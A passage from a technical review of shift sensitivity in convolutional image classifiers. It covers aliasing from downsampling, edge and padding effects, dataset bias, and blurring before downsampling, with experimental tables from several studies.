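A longer shift does not always make a classifier less stable. Gu and colleagues found their networks about equally stable under shifts of 1 and 16 pixels, and more stable under shifts of 4 or 8 pixels. They suspected that the convolutional architecture caused this. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks based on VGG, whose accuracy recovered when the shift was a multiple of the step between pooling windows and dropped at shifts in between.

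Step size alone can't explain the result at 16 pixels, because 16 is also a multiple of 4 and 8. Moving the crop 16 pixels may bring in enough new content at the edge to cancel the benefit of the alignment.

In Shifman and Weiss's test, ResNet-50's flip rate was 5.5% for one-pixel shifts and 8.4% for random shifts of up to 9 pixels, so most of the instability was already present at one pixel.

### One shift or the worst of many

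Azulay and Weiss tested one fixed change per photograph. A stricter test, such as the "Image Vulnerability" score, applies many shifts to each photograph and counts a failure if any of them changes the prediction. It therefore gives higher failure rates for the same network.

Suppose random shifts change 5% of predictions on a set of 1,000 photographs. Every photograph's prediction might change on 5% of shifts, or the predictions for 100 photographs might change on half of all shifts while the other 900 never change. For both cases, the table gives the expected number of photographs whose prediction changes at least once when a tester tries several random shifts on each.

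| Shifts tried per photograph | Every photograph flips on 5% of shifts | 100 photographs flip on half of all shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 98 | 75 |
| 10 | 401 | 100 |
| 25 | 723 | 100 |

The first column of results is $1000\,(1-0.95^k)$ for k shifts, and the second is $100\,(1-0.5^k)$. After 25 shifts, the first network looks about seven times as fragile as the second.

Real networks fall between these extremes. Shifman and Weiss measured both quantities for ResNet-50. The number of shifts in this table includes every combination of horizontal and vertical moves up to the limit.

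| Largest shift | Possible shifts | Flips on a random shift | Photographs that some shift flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 8 | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| 3 pixels | 48 | 6.9% | 21.8% |
| 5 pixels | 120 | 7.6% | 25.9% |
| 9 pixels | 360 | 8.4% | 30.2% |

At least one of eight one-pixel shifts changed the top class for 13.6% of photographs. If these changes had been spread at random, the figure would have been about 36%, so they were concentrated on a minority of photographs. About 70% kept their top class under all 360 shifts of up to 9 pixels. Systems that answer questions about pictures show the same gap between the average rate of change and the share of images ever affected. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, found that small cyclic shifts changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers on average but affected 19% of images at least once.

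Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, searched over much larger changes, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 24 pixels for ImageNet pictures 299 pixels wide. Their grid combined five horizontal positions, five vertical positions and 31 angles, giving 775 versions of each picture. A person would notice most of these changes but could still easily name the object.

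They reported accuracy instead of how often predictions changed. In the worst-case rows below, a picture counts as correct only if ResNet-50 correctly classified every version it was given. The model's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 76.0%.

| Test | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random change | 73.2% | 67.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random changes | not reported | not reported | 47.8% |
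| Worst on the grid | 60.4% | 45.0% | 31.4% |

A random shift lowered the network's accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, while the worst shift on the grid lowered it by more than 15. The random result is closer to what would happen with a camera that moves without regard to the classifier, and the worst-case result is closer to what an attacker could achieve by choosing the position.

Trying ten random positions and angles for each picture caused about 63% of the drop in accuracy that trying the full grid of 775 did, and it required no knowledge of the network's weights. Engstrom and colleagues also tried a standard attack that uses the weights to follow the gradient of the network's error step by step towards a worse position and angle. It lowered accuracy only to 63.1%, about the same as one random change. The error rises and falls irregularly as the picture moves and turns, so the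 attack often stops at a small local peak.

Shifting and rotating also push parts of the picture out of the frame, which could have caused some of the failures. To check, Engstrom and colleagues trained new networks on pictures with a black margin wide enough to keep the whole picture visible when it moved. Accuracy still fell from 73.6% on unmoved pictures to 28.0% under the worst shift, so lost content was not the main cause. The result is also relevant to the dispute over embedding, because these networks had seen black margins throughout training and still failed when the picture moved within them.

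## Why are convolutional networks sensitive to small shifts?

In principle, an object's position shouldn't matter to a convolutional network, because the network runs the same kernels over every part of a picture. If the object moves one pixel to the right, the pattern it causes in a feature map should also move one place to the right. This is called shift equivariance. ResNet-50 then averages each final feature map to a single number, and an average doesn't depend on the order of the values. The output should therefore stay the same when the picture shifts, a property called shift invariance. Kunihiko Fukushima made a similar argument in the 1980s for the neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks.

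Azulay and Weiss put the argument more precisely. Let r(x) be the response of a feature detector at position x, and suppose that shifting the picture by any distance shifts the responses by the same distance and changes nothing else. The sum of r(x) over all positions then has the same terms in a different order, so neither the sum nor the average changes.

The reasoning holds if the network keeps a response for every position and the edges of the picture do not affect the responses. Most convolutional networks meet neither condition, because downsampling discards most of the responses and the edges affect the ones that remain.

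### A max-pooling example

Zhang illustrates the effect of downsampling with the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling with a window of 2 and a stride of 2 takes the larger value of each successive pair, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row by one step before pooling changes the result to 1, 1, 1, 1.

Splitting max-pooling into two steps makes the cause easier to see. The first takes the larger value of every neighbouring pair, including overlapping pairs, and the second keeps every other result. In this table, a value shifted off the left edge re-enters on the right.

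| Step | Original row | Row shifted one step to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Larger value of every neighbouring pair | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Every second result | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Sum of the kept results | 2 | 4 |

After the first step takes the maximum, the middle row shifts along with the input and adds up to 6 both times. The second step causes the difference because it always keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh results, wherever the pattern is. A network that averaged the four kept values would get 0.5 before the shift and 1 after it, and every class score that depends on this feature would change.

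### The sampling theorem

Any signal can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. By the sampling theorem, regularly spaced samples determine the whole signal if there are more than two per cycle of its fastest wave. A stride of 2 keeps every second value, so the kept values determine the signal if each wave takes more than four of the original values to repeat.

A pattern that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 changes too fast to be captured by keeping every second value. The result is all zeros or all ones, depending on which value comes first, so the alternating pattern looks constant. This distortion is called aliasing. Zhang compares it to the wheels in films that seem to spin backwards because the camera takes too few frames per turn.

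Aliasing accounts exactly for the change from 2 to 4 in the example. Number the places from 0, and call the values in the table's middle row g[n]. For the original input, they are the sum of a constant, a slow wave and a fast alternation:

$$g[n]=\tfrac34-\tfrac12\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi n}{2}\right)-\tfrac14(-1)^n .$$

The network keeps four values. Whether they are at the even or the odd places, the constant adds 3 to their sum and the slow wave adds 0. The alternation adds −1/4 at each even place and +1/4 at each odd place. The even places therefore sum to 3 − 1 = 2, and the odd places, which the network keeps after the shift, sum to 3 + 1 = 4.

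### Shiftability

Engineers knew about this problem long before deep learning. In *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992) studied wavelet transforms, which split a signal into bands of coarser and finer detail and keep only a few samples of each band. In one example, all of a signal's content fell on a single sample in one band, but shifting the signal by one step spread its content across many samples in several bands.

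Simoncelli and colleagues concluded that no system of convolution and subsampling can be fully shift-invariant, and proposed a weaker property called shiftability. A band is shiftable if interpolating between the retained samples gives its response at any position. Individual samples still change when the signal moves, but together they carry the same information. The condition for shiftability is the one in the sampling theorem. They also proved that a band is shiftable if and only if the sum of its squared samples stays the same under every shift of every input.

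A steady ramp (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on) shows the difference between shiftability and equivariance. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same max-pooling to this ramp and gets 1, 3, 5 before a one-step shift and 2, 4, 6 after it. Every sample changes, so equivariance fails, but each missing value lies halfway between its neighbours, so interpolation recovers it. Interpolation doesn't work in Zhang's example, where the kept values are 0, 1, 0, 1 and halfway interpolation would give 0.5, but the missing values are all 1.

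Azulay and Weiss extended the idea to networks that end with global averaging. If a feature map is shiftable, they showed, its sum over the kept positions is shift-invariant. Let $x_i$ be the kept positions and B the function that interpolates between them, so that

$$r(x)=\sum_i B(x-x_i)\,r(x_i).$$

Adding up the responses at all positions, and changing the order of the two sums, gives

$$\sum_x r(x)=\sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i)=K\sum_i r(x_i).$$

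Moving B along the row doesn't change its total, so the inner sum K is the same for every kept position. The sum over the kept positions is therefore the full sum divided by K. The full sum doesn't change when the picture shifts, so neither does the sum over the kept positions.

For a stride of 2, K is 2. If the max-pooled row in Zhang's example had been shiftable, the kept values would have added up to 3 both times, half the row's total of 6, but they added up to 2 and 4.

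The result also suggests that detectors with very narrow responses make a network sensitive to shifts. For example, a detector for a dog's eye might respond only when the eye is exactly at the centre of its window. With a stride of 2, it would respond to an eye on an even pixel but miss one on an odd pixel. A detector with a broader response would give one strong value for the even pixel and perhaps two weaker values, with the same total, for the odd one. Azulay and Weiss extend the argument to images whose parts move by different amounts, such as when an animal shifts its posture slightly, as long as everything within a detector's view moves together.

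Making every feature map smooth enough would restore invariance to shifts. The textbook way to do this is to blur before downsampling, but the network's nonlinear steps can reintroduce fine detail afterwards.

### Which shifts are safe

Downsampling preserves some shifts exactly. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Mouton, Myburgh and Davel, 2021) takes the row 3, 2, 5, 2, 4, 1, 6, 3, 4, 6, 5, 5, surrounds it with zeros, and keeps every fourth value. The sums in the last column are not from the paper.

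| Shift to the right | Non-zero values kept | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3, 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 5, 6, 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 4 | 11 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 5, one place further along | 10 |

Shifting the row by 4 aligns it with the sampling positions again, so the output keeps the same values and moves by one place. There are four different outputs, and an image, which can shift in two directions, would have 4 × 4 = 16. Mouton and colleagues call this agreement at multiples of the stride "shiftability", but Simoncelli and colleagues meant something else by the word.

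Zhang calls the property periodic shift invariance. It explains why the networks in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* regained accuracy when the shift was a multiple of the step between pooling windows. In a deep network, the period is the product of all the strides. VGG networks halve their feature maps five times, so the period is 2⁵ = 32 pixels, and exact invariance holds for only one in 32² = 1,024 possible shifts. Azulay and Weiss give this product as 60 for InceptionResNetV2, which leaves one shift in 3,600. Neither network is exactly invariant to a one-pixel shift. A shift that changes the scores can still leave the prediction the same if the change is smaller than the leading class's margin.

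### Where the network loses equivariance

Zhang looked for where equivariance breaks down in a 13-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. He used shifts and convolutions that wrap around the edges of the picture, so the borders could not affect the result. For every layer and every possible shift, he compared the features produced by shifting the picture before running the network with those produced by running the network first and then shifting its features. In a perfectly equivariant layer, the two are identical.

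The features of the shifted image matched the shifted features of the original in every layer up to and including the step of the first pooling layer that takes the maximum. This equivariance failed when the network then discarded every second value, except for shifts that were multiples of two pixels. Each further pooling layer doubled the required multiple. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so after five pooling layers the only cyclic shifts guaranteed to leave the features unchanged are those that return the image to its starting position.

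Azulay and Weiss took three networks trained on ImageNet and, at various depths, trained a new final layer to classify photographs from the features at that depth. They then moved the crop by one pixel and counted how often the predicted class changed. It changed for fewer than 5% of photographs when the classifier used early layers, and the rate rose with depth.

This result alone doesn't prove that downsampling is responsible, because deeper features have also passed through more nonlinear steps and respond to more specific patterns. Zhang's maps are better evidence because they separate the effect of taking the maximum from the effect of the downsampling that follows. Mouton and colleagues also trained a small CIFAR-10 network with no downsampling and with global averaging at the end, and none of its predictions changed when the picture moved within a black margin.

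Azulay and Weiss plotted features that suggest why the problem varies between architectures. When they moved one picture vertically, the last convolutional layer of VGG16 produced a blurred pattern whose total seemed to stay about the same. The last layers of ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2 produced sharper patterns and responded to the object at only some positions. These plots are only examples, but they fit the theory, since sharp patterns contain the high frequencies that cause aliasing.

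### Networks without global averaging

The argument at the start of this section doesn't apply to AlexNet and VGG, which feed their final feature maps into fully connected layers instead of averaging them. These layers have a separate weight for each position, so the same pattern contributes differently to the scores depending on where it appears, even if the feature maps are perfectly equivariant.

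*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* tests how much fully connected layers contribute to shift sensitivity in VGG-16, using 160 ImageNet categories and shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction. With fully connected layers, average accuracy over all shifts was 9 percentage points lower than for centred pictures. Replacing most of those layers with global averaging reduced the drop to 6 points. A third version added averaged features but also kept features tied to their positions, and its accuracy still dropped by 9 points. Fully connected layers therefore cause part of VGG-16's sensitivity to large shifts, but the experiment is weaker evidence about one-pixel shifts.

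Downsampling can even make networks of this kind more stable under shifts. Downsampling by eight turns an eight-pixel shift in the picture into a shift of one place, so the pattern stays closer to the weights applied to it during training. Mouton and colleagues tested this in small networks by comparing the class scores before and after random shifts of up to 10 pixels. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of scores are proportional. For handwritten digits, downsampling by eight raised the similarity from 0.248 to 0.447.

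On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have more fine detail, the result depended on the size of the pooling window. Downsampling by eight slightly lowered the similarity when the windows were 2 pixels wide, from 0.630 to 0.610, but raised it from 0.618 to 0.791 when they were 5 pixels wide. A larger window makes neighbouring values more alike, so it matters less which of them the network keeps. This agrees with the sampling theorem, under which downsampling does harm only when the values vary too quickly for the stride.

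### Why random crops don't solve the problem

Downsampling explains why shift invariance isn't automatic, but a network could still learn it. Training could produce kernels whose outputs vary slowly enough across the image to be downsampled without aliasing. Random cropping seems to encourage this, because it is as likely to place a photograph in one position as one pixel away, and the label stays the same.

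According to Azulay and Weiss, the weakness of this method is that training rewards correct answers only on the training photographs. A network can reach zero training error by becoming stable for those photographs and similar ones, without learning a general rule about shifts. The range of images on which it is stable then depends on how varied the training photographs are.

ImageNet's pictures are less varied than their number suggests, because people tend to photograph things in similar ways. Azulay and Weiss call this photographer's bias. They marked the positions of the eyes in photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all were close-ups with the dog's face near the centre. Statistical tests on the other categories also showed strong biases in the positions and sizes of objects. Random crops move the face somewhat, but they rarely produce a small terrier in the corner of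 a large scene.

To test the explanation, Azulay and Weiss gave each of 1,000 validation photographs a typicality score. They took each photograph's features from ResNet-50's global averaging layer and averaged their correlations with those of the ten most similar training photographs. A close-up of a dog's face scores high, while a distant dog among several other objects scores low. They then shifted every crop by one pixel. The flip rate was close to zero for the most typical photographs and approached 30% for the least typical ones. Three different networks gave similar curves, which Azulay and Weiss attribute to the networks learning from the same biased photographs.

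This correlation may have other causes. Unusual photographs are probably harder to classify, so near-ties may be more common among them. But near-ties are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since typicality predicted flips better than a network's confidence did. In a separate, more direct experiment, Azulay and Weiss changed the training itself. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of shifted and resized pictures, and stability improved mainly for the range of sizes used in training.

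Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He names training on shifted pictures as the most important factor in shift invariance and calls the architecture secondary. He trained five small networks on handwritten digits centered in a black frame 40 pixels wide, then trained the same five designs on digits shifted by up to 10 pixels in each direction. Both training sets had 50,000 pictures, so any difference came from the shifts, not from extra data.

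He measured how far a network's output moved when he shifted a test digit, divided by the typical distance between outputs for digits of different classes. A value of 1 means that the shift changed the output as much as replacing the digit with one of another class typically would. Every network trained on shifted digits was more stable than every network trained on centred ones. Even a network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, was more stable than one with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained on centred digits.

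The two studies' findings are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Kauderer-Abrams tested digits that resembled the training digits, over the same range of shifts, and Azulay and Weiss also expect training to work in that case. Mouton and colleagues got a similar result. When they trained on digits shifted by up to 8 pixels, the similarity of the scores rose to at least 0.97 in all their networks. None of these digit experiments tests whether the stability carries over to pictures unlike the training set, where Azulay and Weiss found that it failed.

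Kauderer-Abrams's claim that architecture is secondary also depends on which architectures he compared. All five of his networks had a fully connected layer, so none could be shift-invariant by design. He didn't test a network with global averaging and no downsampling, whose architecture alone would make it shift-invariant. His measure also averages distances over many test digits, so it doesn't show how often a one-pixel shift changed the top class.

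### How image borders reveal position

Downsampling and the edges of the picture can both make a convolutional network sensitive to small shifts, but explanations often mention only downsampling. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026), for example, lists two primary sources: aliasing, and strided layers sampling different positions after a shift. The edges can make a network depend on position even if it never downsamples.

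At the edge of an image, part of the kernel extends beyond the picture, and most networks fill the gap with zeros (zero padding). For example, a kernel that copies every value one place to the left turns the row 0, 0, 0, 5 into 0, 0, 5, 0, but turns 5, 0, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 0, 0 because the 5 is moved past the edge. The largest value in the output is 5 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it depends on which side the 5 was on.

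A network can learn to use this. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed identical patches in the top left or bottom right of a picture and trained a network to tell the two positions apart. The network had one convolutional layer with a single kernel, 5 pixels wide, and then took the largest value in the feature map. It classified every picture correctly, whereas a shift-invariant network would have done no better than chance.

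In a deep network, the edges of an image can affect pixels far from them, because each layer passes the effect further inwards. Kayhan and van Gemert repeated the task with small photographs surrounded by wider and wider black borders. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two positions when the border was 128 pixels wide. No pixel in a standard 224-pixel ImageNet picture is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the effect can reach the whole picture. A network whose features each covered only 33 pixels failed when the photographs were far from the edge.

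Networks trained only to classify images also contain information about position. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze the weights of networks trained on ImageNet and trained a small extra layer to predict how far each point in a picture was from the left or right edge. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means all points are in the right order. The extra layer scored 0.933 on ResNet-152's features, 0.742 on VGG16's, and 0.012 when applied directly to the pixels.

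The scores were just as high for completely black pictures, at 0.987 for ResNet-152 and 0.751 for VGG16. A black picture is the same at every point, so the information must come from the network and its treatment of the edges. The correlation within VGG16 rose from 0.101 in the first block of layers to 0.657 in the last.

Global averaging doesn't necessarily remove information about position. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that networks encode position in the differences between feature maps, or channels. If one map responds mostly to objects on the left and another mostly to objects on the right, comparing their averages shows which side the object was on.

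Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether a network would rely on position in the image when it didn't need to. They trained small networks to report whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training pictures, the blocks were always near the top when the red one was on the left and near the bottom when it was on the right. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it.

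| Treatment of the edges | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, reversed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrapping around to the opposite edge | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding, so every pixel meets every kernel weight | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With ordinary zero padding, the network misclassified more than 90% of the reversed pictures, so it had mostly learned to distinguish top from bottom. The last two methods treat all positions equally, and their accuracy didn't depend on the arrangement.

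The first row seems to conflict with the findings of Islam and colleagues, who identify zero padding as the source of position information. When they removed the padding from VGG16, the correlation fell from 0.742 to 0.381. But they kept weights that VGG16 had learned with padding, so removing it may have disrupted features that depended on it. Kayhan and van Gemert trained their network without padding from the start, and it could still use the edges to distinguish positions, because a kernel that never extends past the edge passes over the outermost pixels less often than those in the middle. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), a follow-up by Islam and others, found that zero padding carries more position information than other common types of padding. The more general cause, though, seems to be that the network treats pixels near an edge differently from the rest.

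Position can be useful for classifying images. Sofas tend to be near the bottom of photographs and sky near the top, and Kayhan and van Gemert agree that a network should use such regularities if they help to separate the classes. But the network can also learn accidental regularities, especially from a small training set.

To measure how much the edges contribute to flips, they also trained four ResNets on 200 ImageNet categories, with ordinary and with wider zero padding. They then compared the predictions for pairs of random diagonal shifts of between 1 and 64 pixels. Wider padding raised ResNet-50's consistency, the share of pairs that received the same top class, from 90.2% to 91.4%. Blurring before downsampling raised it to 91.7%, and using both raised it to 92.8%. The combined gain is almost the sum of the separate gains, as one would expect if edges and downsampling were largely separate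 causes. With both changes, about 7% of the pairs still received different top classes. Most of these shifts were much longer than one pixel, so the edges may contribute less to one-pixel flips than they did here.

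## How much does blurring before downsampling help?

Engineers prevent aliasing by blurring a signal before they downsample it. Early convolutional networks did something similar with average pooling, because averaging a neighbourhood is a simple blur. Max-pooling later proved more accurate and largely replaced it, and researchers came to see the two as alternatives. Zhang showed in 2019 that a network can combine them.

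Max-pooling breaks shift equivariance only in the step that discards every second value, so Zhang added a blur just before that step. He called the combination of blurring and downsampling BlurPool.

### Adding the blur

The same idea applies to every kind of layer that downsamples. The ReLU in this table is these networks' usual nonlinear step, which sets negative values to zero.

| Original layer | Zhang's replacement |
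|---|---|
| Max-pooling, stride 2 | Maximum at every position, blur, keep every second value |
| Convolution, stride 2, then ReLU | Convolution at every position, ReLU, blur, keep every second value |
| Average pooling, stride 2 | Blur, keep every second value |

Zhang tested three blurs on ImageNet, with weights [1, 1], [1, 2, 1] and [1, 4, 6, 4, 1], each scaled to sum to 1. Feature maps are two-dimensional, so he multiplied each set of row weights by the same column weights to get a grid. For example, [1, 2, 1] becomes a 3 × 3 grid with 4/16 in the centre, 2/16 at the sides and 1/16 in the corners.

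In Zhang's earlier example, taking the maximum at every position gave the row 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Blurring that row with [1, 2, 1] gives 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. Keeping every second value gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original input and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after a one-step shift. Both sets add up to 3, whereas without the blur they added up to 2 and 4. The individual samples still differ, but by less.

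A stride of 2 is safe only for waves that take more than four values to repeat. The next table shows how much of a wave's height remains after each blur.

| Weights | Wave repeats every 2 values | Every 3 values | Every 6 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1] | 0% | 50% | 87% |
| [1, 2, 1] | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | 0% | 6% | 56% |

An ideal filter would remove the first two waves and leave the third untouched, but Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) point out in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* that its kernel would have to be as wide as the feature map. With a small kernel, a filter that reduces aliasing more also removes more of the detail the network could safely have kept.

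### Consistency on ImageNet

Zhang measured stability with his consistency score. If s and t are two random shifts of an image x, the consistency of a classifier f is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,s,t}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(s(x))=f(t(x))\}\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they don't. For ImageNet he moved only the crop.

Zhang's paper doesn't give the range of these shifts. *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (Hossain, Teng and colleagues, 2021) follows the protocols of Zhang and of Azulay and Weiss, and describes diagonal shifts of 1 to 64 pixels. It reports the same consistency for an ordinary VGG16 as Zhang does, 88.52%. If his range was similar, most of his pairs differed by far more than one pixel. That would help to explain why his ordinary ResNet-50 classified the two images differently in 10.8%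 of pairs, about twice the flip rate that Shifman and Weiss measured for one-pixel shifts.

These are Zhang's 2019 results without a blur and with [1, 4, 6, 4, 1].

| Network | Accuracy, no blur | Accuracy, blur | Consistency, no blur | Consistency, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 56.6% | 78.2% | 82.5% |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 72.3% | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 71.4% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
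| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 77.9% | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 75.0% | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 72.5% | 86.5% | 87.8% |

Blurring before downsampling raised ResNet-50's consistency by 0.8 percentage points with the weakest blur, 1.7 with the middle one and 2.1 with the strongest. Switching to ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers, raised consistency by only 0.6 points. The blurs also raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, while switching to ResNet-101 raised it by 1.2.

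Blurring removed between a tenth and a fifth of the disagreements across the table, so most of them remained. In ResNet-50, they fell from 10.8% to 8.7% of pairs, a reduction of about a fifth. Kayhan and van Gemert found a gain of similar size in their padding experiment.

Zhang left the first strided convolution unchanged in the ResNets, DenseNet, MobileNet and AlexNet because applying it at every position of a full-size image would take too much computation. These networks therefore still downsample once without blurring first.

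The higher accuracy surprised Zhang, since blurring discards information. He suggests that blurring acts as regularization, which discourages the network from fitting accidental details of the training pictures. The gain for ResNet-50 is probably not due to a lucky training run, because when Vasconcelos and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 three times, its accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points around the mean.

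### Blurring compared with training on shifts

Zhang also trained his VGG network on CIFAR-10 with and without random shifts of the training pictures, and tested it with cyclic shifts. Without shifts in training, the [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] blur filter raised consistency from 88.1% to 96.3%. With shifts in training, the filter raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.4%, but accuracy on randomly shifted pictures fell from 93.8% to 93.2%.

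The blur helped much less once the network had learned some stability from its training. ImageNet networks normally train on random crops, which may be one reason their gains were small. On CIFAR-10, a network with a wider blur of seven weights reached 98.1% without any shifted training pictures, more than the ordinary network reached with them.

Zhang tried letting the network learn the weights of the blur, starting from [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]. Accuracy held up, but consistency dropped from 98.4% to 97.3%. He attributes the drop to the lack of an explicit incentive for stability in training. Blurring before taking the maximum also worked slightly less well than blurring after it, because the maximum can create new fine detail.

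The extra computation was modest. Taking the maximum at every position added 3.0% to the network's running time, and a five-weight blur added another 7.6%. Zhang contrasts this with running the network on every possible shift of a CIFAR-10 picture, which would take 1,024 times as much computation.

### Other perturbations and corruptions

On ImageNet-P, blurring with the filter [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] before downsampling lowered ResNet-50's mFR from 58.0 to 51.2 and its mT5D from 78.4 to 71.9. The network's plain average flip probability fell from 7.9% to 6.9%.

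| Perturbation | No blur | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Rotate | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| Scale | 11.3% | 9.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Brightness | 3.0% | 3.2% |

Translate improved most, by 22%, as expected from a method designed for shifts. Noise consists partly of fine detail, which a blur averages away. Brightness was the only one of the ten perturbations that got worse. There is no obvious reason for a blur to help with it, since a brightness change affects large areas of a picture together.

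Accuracy on corrupted images improved as well. ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 76.4 to 73.4, and its average error fell from 60.6% to 58.1%, a larger drop than the 0.9 points on clean images. Error on pixelated images fell from 55.2% to 50.8%. Blurring inside the network even helped with some blurred images, lowering the error on zoom blur from 63.9% to 61.3%, although the error on motion blur rose very slightly.

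### Why predictions still flip

Azulay and Weiss retested Zhang's blurred networks with their own one-pixel shifts. When they shifted a small copy of each image on a black background, the blurred networks still changed their top class about 15% of the time, compared with 18% to 20% for ordinary PyTorch networks. When they moved only the crop, the blurred networks were stable on photographs that resembled the training set but changed up to 20% of their predictions on the least typical ones.

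Hossain and colleagues got similar results for ResNet-101. When images were shrunk and placed on a black background, a one-pixel shift changed 19.8% of the model's predictions without a blur and 13.9% with the [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] blur filter. For VGG16, however, the blur made almost no difference (16.1% against 16.0%).

Azulay and Weiss attribute the remaining flips to the network's nonlinear steps. Their example is a row of zeros with a single 1, which might represent a detector that responds at only one place. They blur the row with the weights [1, 4, 6, 4, 1], without dividing by the sum of the weights.

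| Step | Original row | Row shifted one step to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Blur | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| Keep every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 |
| Subtract 5, then apply ReLU | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 |

Azulay and Weiss give the final sum as 6, but a standard ReLU with a bias of −5 would subtract 5 from that and leave 1. Their figure would be correct if the step passed on any value above 5 unchanged. The original row gives 0 in both versions, so the sum changes with the shift either way.

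Here the blur makes the samples add up to the same total in both positions, so if the network averaged them immediately after downsampling, the result wouldn't depend on the shift. This holds for any row that doesn't run into the edges. With a stride of 2, only a pattern that alternates from one value to the next can make the sums differ, and all three of Zhang's blurs remove that pattern completely. But the individual samples still differ. The response is spread over two samples of 4 in one position and concentrated in a single 6 in the other. The ReLU treats each sample separately, so only the 6 gets past the threshold.

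A better filter wouldn't solve this. In an appendix, Azulay and Weiss repeat the example with an ideal filter. Both sets of samples then add up to 1, but the largest sample is 1 in one position and about 0.64 in the other. A threshold of 0.8 lets through part of the first response and none of the second.

Whether a real network fails in this way depends on its learned weights and thresholds. That fits the retest, in which the networks with blurring were stable on familiar pictures and much less stable on unusual ones.

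### Blurring only where the network needs it

Zhang blurred at nearly every downsampling step. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that only some layers can learn to blur. A kernel wider than one pixel can learn to smooth its input, but a one-pixel kernel can't, because it can only multiply each value by a constant.

ResNet-50 has several layers of the first kind. Each of its blocks adds its output to a copy of its input carried by a shortcut, or skip connection. Where a block halves the height and width of the feature map, the shortcut shrinks the copy to match, using a kernel one pixel wide and a stride of 2. This discards three quarters of the positions without smoothing.

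Vasconcelos and colleagues added fixed blurs at different places in ResNet-50 and recorded its accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

| Where they added a blur | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 76.5% |
| First convolution, whose kernel is 7 pixels wide | 76.1% |
| Shortcuts that downsample | 77.2% |
| All downsampling steps except the first convolution | 77.5% |
| All layers, one small blur each | 73.9% |

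These results fit their theory. Blurring only the shortcuts gave about two thirds of the best gain. Blurring the first convolution, which could already smooth its output, made performance slightly worse. Accuracy fell to about 61% with wider blurs before and after every layer. EfficientNet-B0, whose downsampling layers all have kernels at least 3 pixels wide, gained only about 0.2 points from extra blurring.

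They also put the blur before the ReLU, whereas Zhang put it after. They think the fine detail a ReLU creates does no harm until the next downsampling step, so blurring right after the ReLU throws away information too early.

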